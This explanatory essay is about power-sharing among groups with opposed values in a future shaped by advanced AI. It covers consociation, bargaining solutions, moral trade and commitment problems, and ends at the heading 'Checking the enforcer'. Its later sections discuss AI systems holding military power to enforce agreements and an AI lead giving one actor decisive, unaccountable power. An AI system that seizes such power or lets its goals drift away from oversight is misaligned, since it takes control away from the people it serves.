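# How Groups with Incompatible Values Could Share a Future Shaped by Advanced AI

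## The problem and the basic terms

Power-sharing means rules or practices that guarantee several rival groups a part in government. Countries split by religion, language or ethnicity have used it since at least the nineteenth century, usually to end or prevent civil strife. Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently encountered a version of the same problem on a far larger scale. If advanced AI lets whoever controls it decide which values govern the future, groups with opposed moral views have a reason to fight for that control, but also a reason to look for institutions that would let them share the future.

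### Why advanced AI raises the stakes

No side in a moral dispute has ever won permanently, because rulers die, empires break up, and children drop their parents' beliefs. Advanced AI might weaken these limits and greatly increase what a winning side could gain.

Part of the enlargement is economic growth. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) suppose that machine superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across the board, could speed up growth by orders of magnitude. They calculate that the world economy would have to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, for 5% of its output to pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. Output per person doubled every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. They cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy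 doubles every year, or even every month, once machines match people.

Most of the new resources would lie outside the solar system. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that self-replicating spacecraft could reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, while *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to improve the long-term future, gives a figure of about 10²² star systems. The estimates differ by at least a factor of 100, but on either one, nearly all the resources anyone could ever use are still unclaimed.

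The last change is the prospect of lock-in, in which one set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change for a very long time. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses a stricter definition, a state that civilization is "extremely unlikely to ever leave", and judges lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. It describes two routes. AI systems might enforce a constitution indefinitely, by means examined in a later section. Or groups might divide up space early on, and the first shares would last if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer. Even temporary power could lead to lock-in. A dictator secure for ten years might use them to gain twenty more, and in that time acquire the AI that makes the regime permanent. All of this is conjecture about technology that nobody has built, and the probability is a judgement that isn't based on measurement.

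As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also does a growing share of the research at the leading developers, whose methods for aligning and monitoring it remain imperfect.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, roughly compares the value of ensuring humanity's survival with the value of improving the future if it survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2% of the best future's value (20% times 10%), while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72% (80% times 90%). The inputs are illustrative, though close to MacAskill's own views. But two groups with opposed values could both accept this arithmetic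 and disagree entirely about which futures would provide the additional 72%. MacAskill's response is to aim for what he calls viatopia, a condition in which many moral outlooks can flourish and many futures remain open, rather than for a particular end state. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on how the outlooks conflict.

### Three kinds of incompatibility

Sometimes two groups want different things from different resources, so they can settle their dispute by dividing the resources between them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a hypothetical society in which most people would be content with a free, peaceful and happy civilization. A minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority got the Milky Way and the utilitarians got every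 other accessible galaxy, each side would get almost everything it hoped for.

Other groups want the same resource for different uses. Forethought gives the example of two believers who both value worship but serve different gods. No single act of worship satisfies both, and each would find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist than with the other. Some competing uses can be combined. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might together create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls such values resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy each of them. But the more precisely each side specifies its ideal, the less likely one hybrid is to satisfy both.

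The third kind of conflict arises when each group regards the other's ideal as an evil. Forethought's *The Saturation View* says that, on many theories of population ethics, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to fill it with replicas of a small number of happy beings. Someone who prizes variety and untouched nature could see a galaxy used that way as a catastrophe. Someone who favors the replicas could look at a galaxy of wilderness, full of predators and parasites, and see enormous suffering. Living far apart would not resolve their conflict, because each objects to the other's galaxy existing at all. Bostrom and colleagues recommend giving weakly supported values a small fraction of a very rich society's resources, but only if those values face "no direct opposition".

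It is not always obvious whether a conflict is about principles or cost. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and only slightly about animals. The planner permits factory farming in a poor economy because it makes meat cheap, but discourages it in a rich enough one. Good meat substitutes would remove the dilemma altogether. The conflict is a matter of cost for this planner, but it would be a matter of principle for someone who thinks that people ought to dominate animals.

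### Satiable and linear values

How much a group loses by sharing depends on how its satisfaction grows with its resources. Values are satiable if a limited amount of resources nearly fulfils them and anything more adds little. They are linear if each further unit adds as much as the first. If *V*(*r*) is the value that a group gets from resources *r*, then for linear values *V*(*r*) = *kr*, with *k* constant, so half of all resources gives the group exactly half the value of its best outcome. For satiable values, *V*(*r*) rises steeply and then flattens out below an upper limit.

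The Milky Way bargain works because one side is satiable. The galaxy has over a hundred billion stars, so if 10²² star systems are accessible, as estimated, the utilitarians give up a few parts in a hundred billion. Two groups with linear values and different aims can't make this kind of bargain, because each loses the full value of every star the other gets.

The shape of the curve also affects how willing a group is to gamble. A group with linear values that maximises expected value is indifferent between half the universe for certain and a coin toss for all of it, while a group with satiable values much prefers the certain half. Bostrom and colleagues think most individuals have a similar preference about power, and would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

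So it matters which kind of values people will have once they are very rich. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an argument that wealth would push them towards linear values. Let a person's utility be *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is goods the person enjoys and *y* is moral goods. The function *f* flattens out while *g* stays roughly linear. A poor person spends mostly on *x*. Past a certain level of wealth, another unit of *x* adds almost nothing, so nearly all further spending goes to *y*, even if the person's moral concern was weak at first. This could complicate sharing, since people who are easy to satisfy today might later compete for the same galaxies.

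Evidence from today's rich gives the argument little support. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But the argument concerns people far richer than any billionaire today. Linear wants also need not be moral, since someone might just want to own galaxies or build ever more shrines to a favoured god.

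### Four families of arrangement

Groups that disagree about values can govern jointly through common institutions. They can divide territory and each rule a part of it. They can trade, each giving way on what it cares about less, which is called moral trade when the parties' motives are moral. Or they can limit what whoever holds power may do to the rest. Most real settlements combine these approaches. Dividing territory looks well suited to groups that want different resources. It helps much less when groups abhor each other's way of life, because they would need limits on what anyone may do even within their own territory.

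The best-known model of joint government comes from Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-born political scientist. Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, lists eleven decisions to share power, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994, most of them made under actual or threatened violence. The same four devices recur:

- a government that includes representatives of all the important rival groups;
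- as much autonomy as possible for each group;
- proportional shares of seats and appointments;
- a formal or informal minority veto on the most vital matters.

Lijphart named the combination consociation, reviving a term the German theorist Althusius had used in 1603. The veto protects a group's vital interests, the matters it regards as basic to its identity or life chances. Language policy is a common example, but much of the practical difficulty is deciding what else qualifies.

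Lijphart reports that none of these countries except South Africa modeled its settlement on an earlier one. Colombia's peacemakers in 1958 knew nothing of the Dutch settlement of 1917 or the Lebanese pact of 1943. He concludes that power-sharing was the rational choice in the circumstances. The list does suggest that frightened leaders tend to arrive at the same design, but it cannot show that the design works, because it contains only countries that adopted it. Lijphart was confident enough in the model to recommend it. *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004) urges constitution-writers to start from proportional elections, parliamentary government and constitutionally required power-sharing in the cabinet.

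Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of law and ethnic conflict, holds the main rival view. He would change what politicians must do to win. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, contrasts two kinds of coalition. A consociational coalition brings all the antagonists together after an election. In a "centripetal" coalition, moderates from different groups join voluntarily before the election because they need each other's voters. His chief example is Malaysia, where Malay, Chinese and Indian parties pooled their votes in mixed districts in the 1950s to beat extremists on both sides. Lijphart lists Malaysia as consociational, but Horowitz denies that it ever was. Nigeria pursues the same end by requiring a winning presidential candidate to have support spread across two-thirds of the states.

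Horowitz admits that this remedy may not last. Malaysia's dominant Malay party gradually had the electoral map redrawn so that Chinese votes counted for less, and the original bargain weakened. Consociations, by contrast, tend to be too hard to change. Each group can block the others, so the government stalls on the questions the agreement was supposed to settle, and minorities who fear the alternatives refuse any reform.

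Getting either system adopted is hard because majorities want majority rule and minorities want protection from it. Horowitz counted 78 countries that had serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010 in the regions where he finds such conflict most intense, from the Caribbean through Africa to Eastern Europe and Asia. About 20 adopted even one power-sharing device or practice in central government. Nine of the arrangements proved durable, and between four and six achieved a reasonable degree of sustained power-sharing. He calls the figures approximate, and the regions leave out Belgium and Northern Ireland, but even allowing for this, few of the countries achieved lasting power-sharing.

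Groups are more willing to adopt safeguards when none of them knows who will end up with power. When Nigeria left military rule in 1978, no group knew which would be the next victim, so all had reason to want safeguards. Bostrom and colleagues see similar uncertainty about AI, since nobody is sure who will build the decisive systems. That uncertainty may be shrinking, because a few companies are now well ahead of the rest.

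### Inclusive, dispersive and constraining institutions

Researchers need categories broader than either man's model to compare many countries at once. *Powersharing and Democratic Survival* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2016) starts from three everyday uses of the word "share", each with a political counterpart. Inclusive institutions bring groups into central government, much as a family shares a celebration by enjoying it together. Dispersive institutions hand powers to regions, as heirs share an estate by splitting it. Constraining institutions limit what any ruler may do, as motorists share the road by not forcing one another off it. Graham and colleagues examined 19 rules recorded for 180 countries from 1975 to 2010 and found that the rules do cluster in these three groups.

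| Type | Rules counted | Countries that score high |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Mandatory grand coalition or unity government, mutual veto, reserved executive posts, reserved seats, mandatory inclusion in the army | Bosnia, Cyprus, Lebanon |
| Dispersive | Regional control of taxes, schools and police; elected regional executives and legislatures; regional seats in the upper house | United States, Mexico, India |
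| Constraining | Two protections for religion, bans on soldiers as legislators and on ethnic parties, judicial review, three rules on judges' tenure and constitutional role | Finland, Spain, Taiwan, Singapore |

These types correspond to governing jointly, dividing territory and limiting power. The data don't cover trade, so evidence on it has to come from models and experiments. The data also mainly record what the law prescribes, which can differ greatly from what happens in practice. Cyprus, for example, scores high on inclusion for the whole period from 1975, although Greek Cypriots had overthrown the joint government in 1963.

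### Why constitutions serve as evidence

Constitutions for divided societies are the nearest available test of how groups with incompatible values could share power, since no country has yet reserved seats for utilitarians and their critics. These constitutions bind groups that distrust one another and are sometimes armed, and there are decades of records of what happened after they were signed. The groups' fear is also similar. Horowitz describes an ethnic majority that can dominate minorities "seemingly in perpetuity", which is lock-in on the scale of one country.

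The main reason for caution is that the drafters had ethnic and religious communities in mind, not moral theories. People rarely leave the ethnic group they were born into, but they can change their minds about ethics or hold parts of several theories at once. Horowitz notes that two consociations, the Netherlands and Austria, turned into ordinary majority rule, and that religion and class divided both. After the Second World War, people drifted away from their churches, a new middle class grew, and the old blocs broke up. Groups defined by moral conviction might dissolve in the same way, and fixed shares of power would then go to blocs with hardly any members. Advanced AI could also have the opposite effect and make convictions more lasting. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a ruler could choose never to hear the arguments that might change his mind, and convictions held that way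 could outlast any ethnic loyalty.

The claims differ too. Communities in Belfast or Beirut have mostly wanted safety, jobs, schools and a say in who governs them, and a modest amount of each meets much of the need. A constitution's success in satisfying such claims does not show that it could satisfy two groups with linear values. Failures may not carry over directly either, because Horowitz concentrates on countries where one group has a clear majority or a strong plurality, and no moral theory has nearly that large a following.

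## Bargaining models: when sharing beats fighting for control

Suppose two equally strong groups want the same stock of resources, and call its size 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning a fight for it. The fight would destroy 20% of the stock, so the winner would end up with 0.8 and the loser with nothing. The groups could also divide the stock evenly without fighting, or toss a coin for all of it. In this simple model of the choice between sharing a future and fighting to control it, the best option depends on how a group's satisfaction grows with its resources.

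| Value of resources *r* | Fight | Even split | Peaceful lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *V* = *r* | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root: *V* = √*r* | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Square: *V* = *r*² | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Each figure is the expected value to one group. With linear values, fighting is worth half of 0.8, or 0.40, and splitting is worth 0.50. Square-root values have diminishing returns, of which satiable values are the extreme case. Half the resources then provide 71% of the value of having everything, so splitting is clearly better than fighting. Squared values have increasing returns, so half the resources are worth only a quarter of the whole, and both groups would rather fight than split.

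Only fairly strong increasing returns produce that preference. If fighting destroys 20% of the resources, value has to grow faster than about the 1.5th power of resources before fighting beats the split. Even groups whose value grows with the square of resources would choose the split if the fight destroyed more than 29%. The lottery beats fighting in every row because it offers the same odds and destroys nothing. However, the loser of the lottery must hand over everything while its forces are still intact, and may break its promise.

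An uneven split can also be better for both groups than fighting. If both have linear values, each gains from any peaceful share above 40%, so both prefer any division between 40:60 and 60:40 to a fight. With square-root values, a 20% share is enough, and the range widens to between 20:80 and 80:20. With squared values, each group demands at least 57%, so no division suits both.

Overconfidence can have the same effect as increasing returns. If each of two groups with linear values thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting, but sharing can't give both more than half. The even split fails once both put their chances above 62.5%.

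### Compromise between opposed ideals

The resources in this model are interchangeable, whereas people in moral disputes usually care about some things more than others. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses this difference in an example. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitat is lost. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. Each side rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so racing has an expected value of 50 for each.

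The welfarists then offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of everything for diversity, and add lifelike robots and simulated animals that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this 60% as good as total victory. Both sides then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

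On a graph with one side's value on each axis, a straight line between the two outright victories represents every possible gamble between them. The available compromises form a curve that bulges above the line, and the size of the bulge is the gain from compromise. If the two ideals conflict completely, there is no bulge. Tomasik gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips and has a two-thirds chance of winning against one that wants only staples. If both are indifferent to risk, a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources is worth exactly as much to the first AI as its chance of getting everything, so a deal would save only what they would lose by fighting. But if someone found a way to make staples that hold paperclips inside them, the second AI would have something to offer and could ask for more than a third of the resources in return.

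Tomasik also describes someone who would refuse to compromise because they think the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This person would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the reachable matter to a guarantee of half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. That guess is plausible for people today, but designers could give an AI system values like these.

### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015) found similar gains among people with ordinary commitments. His paper *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." In the central case, both parties think the exchange makes the world better, but the definition also covers a meat-eater who turns vegetarian only because a campaigner pays for it.

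Ord's main example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who gives little to the poor. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will donate 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause that matters much more to the other.

Direct opponents can trade too, provided they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the donations would cancel out, both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The trade can still work if they disagree about some of the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two political donations as worth the same as one gift of $500 to their own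 side. Each should therefore accept the trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side's campaign.

Sometimes no single option is better for both parties than acting separately. Ord imagines two people who could achieve more by spending an afternoon on the same project, but each thinks joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone on their own. If this happens every week, they can alternate between projects. If it happens only once, they can toss a coin, or one can join the other's project in return for a donation to a favorite charity.

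Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul has given up meat, which she could check. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have done so without the deal, and even Paul may not be sure of that. Trade can also reward bad behavior, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will offer them something to stop. And people outside the deal may not think it has improved the world.

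The little practical experience with moral trade comes from American elections. In 2000 and 2004, websites matched thousands of voters who wanted to swap votes between safe and swing states. In 2012, a site called Repledge offered to cancel matching Republican and Democratic donations and send the money to charities, but it closed before arranging any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about campaign finance law. Ord concludes that moral trade has large unrealized gains. This record also fits a less hopeful explanation, that people give to political campaigns partly to show which side they are on and would get no satisfaction from a cancelled donation.

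### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

When many compromises would beat fighting, the parties still have to choose one. Bargaining theory starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Write it as (*d*₁, *d*₂), and write (*u*₁, *u*₂) for the utilities the two parties would get from a possible agreement. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, argued that rational parties would choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains:

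(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions. There must be no available alternative that both parties prefer. If their situations are symmetrical, they must gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen must leave the result unchanged. The units used to measure each party's utility must not affect the result either. In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter small possessions such as a pen and a bat, and Bill gains 12 while Jack gains 5. We can't conclude that Bill did better, because his units have no fixed relation to Jack's. The rule doesn't need a common scale of value, which makes it useful for groups with rival moral theories, since those theories don't share one.

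Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from a different set of conditions. For each party, find the highest utility it could get while the other still got its disagreement value, and call these maximums *m*₁ and *m*₂. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement at which both parties get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

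(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*m*₂ − *d*₂)

This rule replaces Nash's condition about removed options with a requirement that expanding the range of possible agreements in a party's favor must never leave that party worse off.

The two rules agree in an example by Cleo Nardo, whose plan for dividing the cosmos is discussed in a later section. One group cares mostly about resources near Earth and the other mostly about distant galaxies. Let *x* be the second group's share of nearby resources and *y* its share of distant ones. The first group's utility is 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*), and the second's is *x* + 100*y*. If they start from an even split, each has 50.5. Under both rules, the first group takes everything nearby and the second takes everything distant, so *x* = 0, *y* = 1, and each has 100. Each gains 49.5, which is 99% of the most it could gain without leaving the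 other worse off than under the even split. Any further concession would lower one group's utility by 100 times as much as it raised the other's.

When preferences are this complementary, even large differences in power have little effect. Suppose the first group had a 90% chance of winning everything in a costless fight. The disagreement point would then be 90.9 for the first group and 10.1 for the second. The Nash solution would still give each side 100, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give the weaker group about 93.

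### Linear values and similar values

Both groups in Nardo's example have linear values, and they gain a great deal from trade because they want different resources. Forethought argues that the gains are likely to be much smaller when several parties have linear values and don't care when or where their ideal comes about. Changing the numbers in the example shows why. If each group cares only twice as much about its favorite resources as about the others, trade raises its utility from 1.5 to 2, a gain of 33%, compared with 98% in the original example. If both groups care about all resources equally, neither gains anything from trade.

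Two groups might still find a single use of the resources that serves them both, if their values are resource-compatible. Suppose this hybrid use gives each group a fraction *h* of the value it would get from its own ideal use. Two equal groups with linear values should devote everything to the hybrid only if *h* is more than one half. Forethought doubts that many hybrids would pass this test, because the best use of resources on each linear view is probably very specific.

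Groups with similar outlooks may have less to trade than groups with little in common, which Forethought calls a "narcissism of small differences" effect. The two believers in the previous section, who worship different gods, want the same sites and labor for worship, so neither has anything that the other values more. An environmentalist, by contrast, would lose little by trading a cathedral for a forest. Similarity does help when two groups want the same thing to exist and don't mind who provides it, though deciding who supplies the resources is a separate problem.

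Other differences would still allow some trade. A group that wants to benefit people alive now could get resources early from a group willing to wait. A cautious group could leave a remote galaxy to a bolder one if nobody could tell whether aliens had already settled it. But if the groups are alike in these ways too, how much of its ideal each one gets depends largely on the share of resources it controls before bargaining.

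### How power and timing change the deal

Tomasik uses the ecologists and welfarists to show how much the disagreement point matters. Suppose the best available compromises lie on the curve *E* = 100 − *W*²/100, where *E* is the ecologists' utility and *W* the welfarists'. If each side has an even chance of winning, the Nash solution gives the ecologists about 63 and the welfarists about 61. If the ecologists' chance is 80%, they get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists lose more than 25 points even though nobody's values have changed. Tomasik accepts that compromises will reflect power, whether or not people think this is fair.

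A strong wish to avoid fighting is also a disadvantage in bargaining. In the earlier example, two groups are equally likely to win a fight that would destroy 20% of resources. If one group has linear values and the other has square-root values, the Nash solution gives the linear group about 62% of the resources and the other group 38%. Satiable groups make it easier to reach a deal, and linear groups can exploit this.

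Forethought points out that when groups bargain can matter as much as how power is balanced between them. Suppose 100 units of resources are available. Group A values the first unit at 100, because it provides a comfortable life, and every later unit at 1. Group B values every unit at 1. If they bargain before either owns anything, and both get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives A one unit and B the other 99. Now suppose each group already owns one unit and they bargain over the remaining 98. A already has its comfortable life, so both groups value each additional unit at 1. The Nash solution divides the remainder equally, and each group ends up with 50.

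The choice of solution also makes a large difference in the early bargain, so negotiators who agreed only to "bargain fairly" would have settled very little. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give A about 33 units, because it takes account of the 99 further points A could gain by owning everything. Once both groups are rich, the two rules give the same even split.

In this example, B should press for an early agreement, while A has reason to wait if it expects to grow rich without one. A small movement that expects to gain supporters also has reason to wait, and Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering should not settle early for minor concessions. But waiting is risky, and Tomasik compares the choice to a startup's decision about whether to sell. The discount company Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its stock market value had fallen below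 that.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Bargainers may also disagree about what will happen. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider two parties who will jointly own an AI system and must agree in advance on its policy. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs. If the parties have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the system should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell proved that fixed weights are inadequate when the parties' beliefs differ.

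Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even division is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can offer them this. It will always halve the cake if the weights are roughly equal, and otherwise it will favor the same person whatever the color.

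The general result describes how the weights must move. At each step, the system multiplies a principal's original weight by the probability which that principal's beliefs assigned to everything the system has observed so far. Write *P*₁ and *P*₂ for those probabilities. The ratio of the weights is then

*w*₁*P*₁ : *w*₂*P*₂

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1 in Alice's favor. Whoever predicted better therefore gains influence. Critch (2017) had derived the same rule earlier that year in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

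These shifts compound, so after three independent observations that each favor Alice by nine to one, her weight is 729 times Bob's, and his interests hardly affect what the system does. Both accepted the policy because each expected to gain from it. Two groups could agree to share an AI system in the same way, and over a long future one of them could still end up in almost complete control.

The theorem does not show whether the loser would then respect the deal. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could help negotiations provided the principals remain willing to uphold them after the implicit bets have been settled. They leave to future work the case in which the principals keep some active control over the system, which is the usual case for owners of anything. Once Bob has seen that the cake is red, he is due to get nothing, so even a small chance of seizing a slice is worth more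 to him than the agreement, unless breaking his word would hurt him. He need not admit that he was wrong, since he always thought there was a 10% chance of red.

Smaller bets might last longer. If the robot followed the color rule half the time and otherwise halved the cake, Alice and Bob would each expect 23.5, which is less than 27 but more than 20. The loser would have an even chance of getting half the cake. A minimum weight for each principal would have a similar effect. It would give up some of the gain that both expect at the start so that the loser still has something to protect.

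Differences in belief had the opposite effect in the fight at the start of this section, where two overconfident groups could not agree on a split. The cake's color makes it easy to find out who was right, but two groups that disagree about who would win a war may find out only by fighting unless they have a similarly easy test of strength. Forethought suggests that superintelligent advice could make people's expectations more alike, which would reduce both the danger of overconfidence and the appeal of bets that depend on different expectations.

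### Assumptions behind the models

Nash assumed that two highly rational people bargain with equal skill and that each knows exactly what the other wants. He also considered only situations in which neither can affect the other's welfare without consent. A group that can make the world worse for its rivals can gain further leverage through extortion, which the calculations above leave out.

Full knowledge is a demanding assumption because parties can gain by lying. In Nardo's example, suppose the first group claims to value distant resources at 80 when it really values them at 1. Under the Nash solution, it would then receive about 18% of them. The lie would raise the first group's true utility by less than a fifth of a point and lower the second group's by more than 18 points.

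Adding a third group can make an agreement unstable. Suppose there are three equal groups, and any two are certain to defeat the third in a fight that destroys 20% of resources. An equal division gives each group a third, but two allies could get 40% each by fighting. Both therefore have reason to abandon the agreement, and the excluded group then has reason to offer one of them a better deal. Tomasik cites three proposals for dividing gains among several parties, which can recommend different allocations, and sees no clear reason to expect one of them to prevail.

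The models also require that people be willing to trade off anything they value. In Nash's theory, if someone ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst must be as good to them as the middle one. A believer who would accept no risk to a holy place, whatever the prize, doesn't meet this condition. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they may exchange it for another sacred value.

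Bargaining models give no direct weight to those who can't bargain. Any agreement would affect the wild animals in Tomasik's example, but their suffering counts only because the welfarists care about it. People not yet born also count only if someone in the bargain cares about them.

Finally, whether a deal exists can depend on a number that nobody has measured. Tomasik assumes that the ecologists would rate the compromise at 60. If they found robot wolves repellent and rated it at 45, they would choose the race instead.

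## Commitment problems, enforcement by AI, and threats

A deal that both sides prefer to fighting can still fail if one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard account of this commitment problem. Fearon asked why wars recur when some peaceful division would usually suit both sides better. He argued that rational leaders miss that division for two main reasons: they may bluff about their strength to get a better bargain, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. He was less convinced by a third explanation, that some disputed things can't be divided, because the parties can usually add side payments or take turns.

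### Shifting power

Suppose groups A and B share a resource that yields one unit a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes everything that remains, and each side loses 0.1 units. B has a 50% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance from next year on.

| Outcome | B gets | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Peace with no way to enforce promises | at most 1.8 | at least 8.2 |
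| Lasting even split | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If B fights now, it expects 4.9 units (half of ten, less the 0.1 cost of fighting). If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most this year's whole unit. Next year nine units will remain, and a fight for them will be worth only 0.8 to B (10% of nine, less 0.1), so A will never need to concede more than that. Peace would therefore give B at most 1.8 units, so B fights. Both would do better with a lasting even split, and A would gladly promise one today. But B knows that once A is stronger, A can raise its take over the last nine years from 4.5 to 8.2 by breaking the promise.

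Increasing the losses from fighting does little to help, because it also lowers what A must offer later. B would still fight unless its own losses came to four units, or 40% of everything at stake. A smaller shift in power helps much more. If B's chance of winning fell only to 45%, peace could be worth 4.95 units to B, and B would accept it.

Fearon's own model has no final year. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be A's chance of winning before and after the shift, *c* the cost of war to B, and δ the weight that each side gives to the next period relative to the present one. B attacks when

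δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

When the parties are very patient, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so even a small gain in A's strength can lead to war. Groups that care about the distant future are patient in this sense, which makes the problem worse for them.

Nobody in this model is greedy, mistaken or dishonest. B fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, even though it does not expect an attack. Fearon thinks a fear of this kind made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though he doubts that it caused the war on its own. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint.

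The same difficulty arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Powell (2006) argued that such disputes share a basic mechanism with preventive wars and with attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first. Data centers resemble the islands because a group that gives some up in a settlement also weakens its position in the next negotiation.

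### A lead in AI

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier promises, including any promise to share its new wealth. Its rivals might therefore attack before it gains that advantage, even though they would much prefer a guaranteed share of the wealth to a nuclear war. The estimate is one person's judgement, but the argument needs only a large and fairly predictable shift in power.

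The group that expects to lead also has a reason to solve the commitment problem, since its rivals might otherwise attack while it is still vulnerable. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers used to let their rivals make "compensating" gains for this purpose. A leading AI developer might similarly share chips or models, but its rivals would need to know how much it had kept. Satellite images can show the size of a data center but not what runs inside it, and the leading developers already have stronger models than they have released.

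### How AI could enforce an agreement

Foreign troops or judges sometimes uphold a country's constitution, but no outsider could police a group with a decisive lead in AI. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the parties could build an enforcer themselves. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years.

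The parties would first record what they had agreed. The text would leave many cases open, so they would also store AI minds, or digital copies of human ones, that could judge how the agreement applied to new situations. Error correction would protect the record against random damage. In the simplest method, a computer stores each digit three times and uses the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion.

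They would then keep copies in many places and replace any that were lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase them all.

An AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals, so perfect storage would not be enough. The institution could regularly return its systems to a tested state and have less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones. For a hard case, it could start several fresh copies of the original judge, show each the evidence in a different order, and have them vote.

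Finally, the parties would give these systems enough power, including military power, to uphold the compromise. AI would do all the essential work, so people could not stop the institution by refusing to cooperate. It would also watch for anyone trying to build weapons of mass destruction, create a rival power, or escape into unclaimed space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that AI systems with chosen goals "could provide a solution to commitment problems" in this way.

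They consider the arguments about storage and defense solid, but are less sure that designers could give AI the right goals and keep those goals from drifting. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think even a trillion years of stability is more likely than not to be possible. They are describing what people could build and do not predict that anyone will build it.

A perfect enforcer would secure the even split in the example, but an imperfect one might not, because if enforcement failed, B would get 0.8 over the last nine years instead of 4.5. B should accept the even split only if it is at least 97% sure the enforcer will work. If A also gave B all of the first year's output, B would need to be only 84% sure.

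### Checking the enforcer

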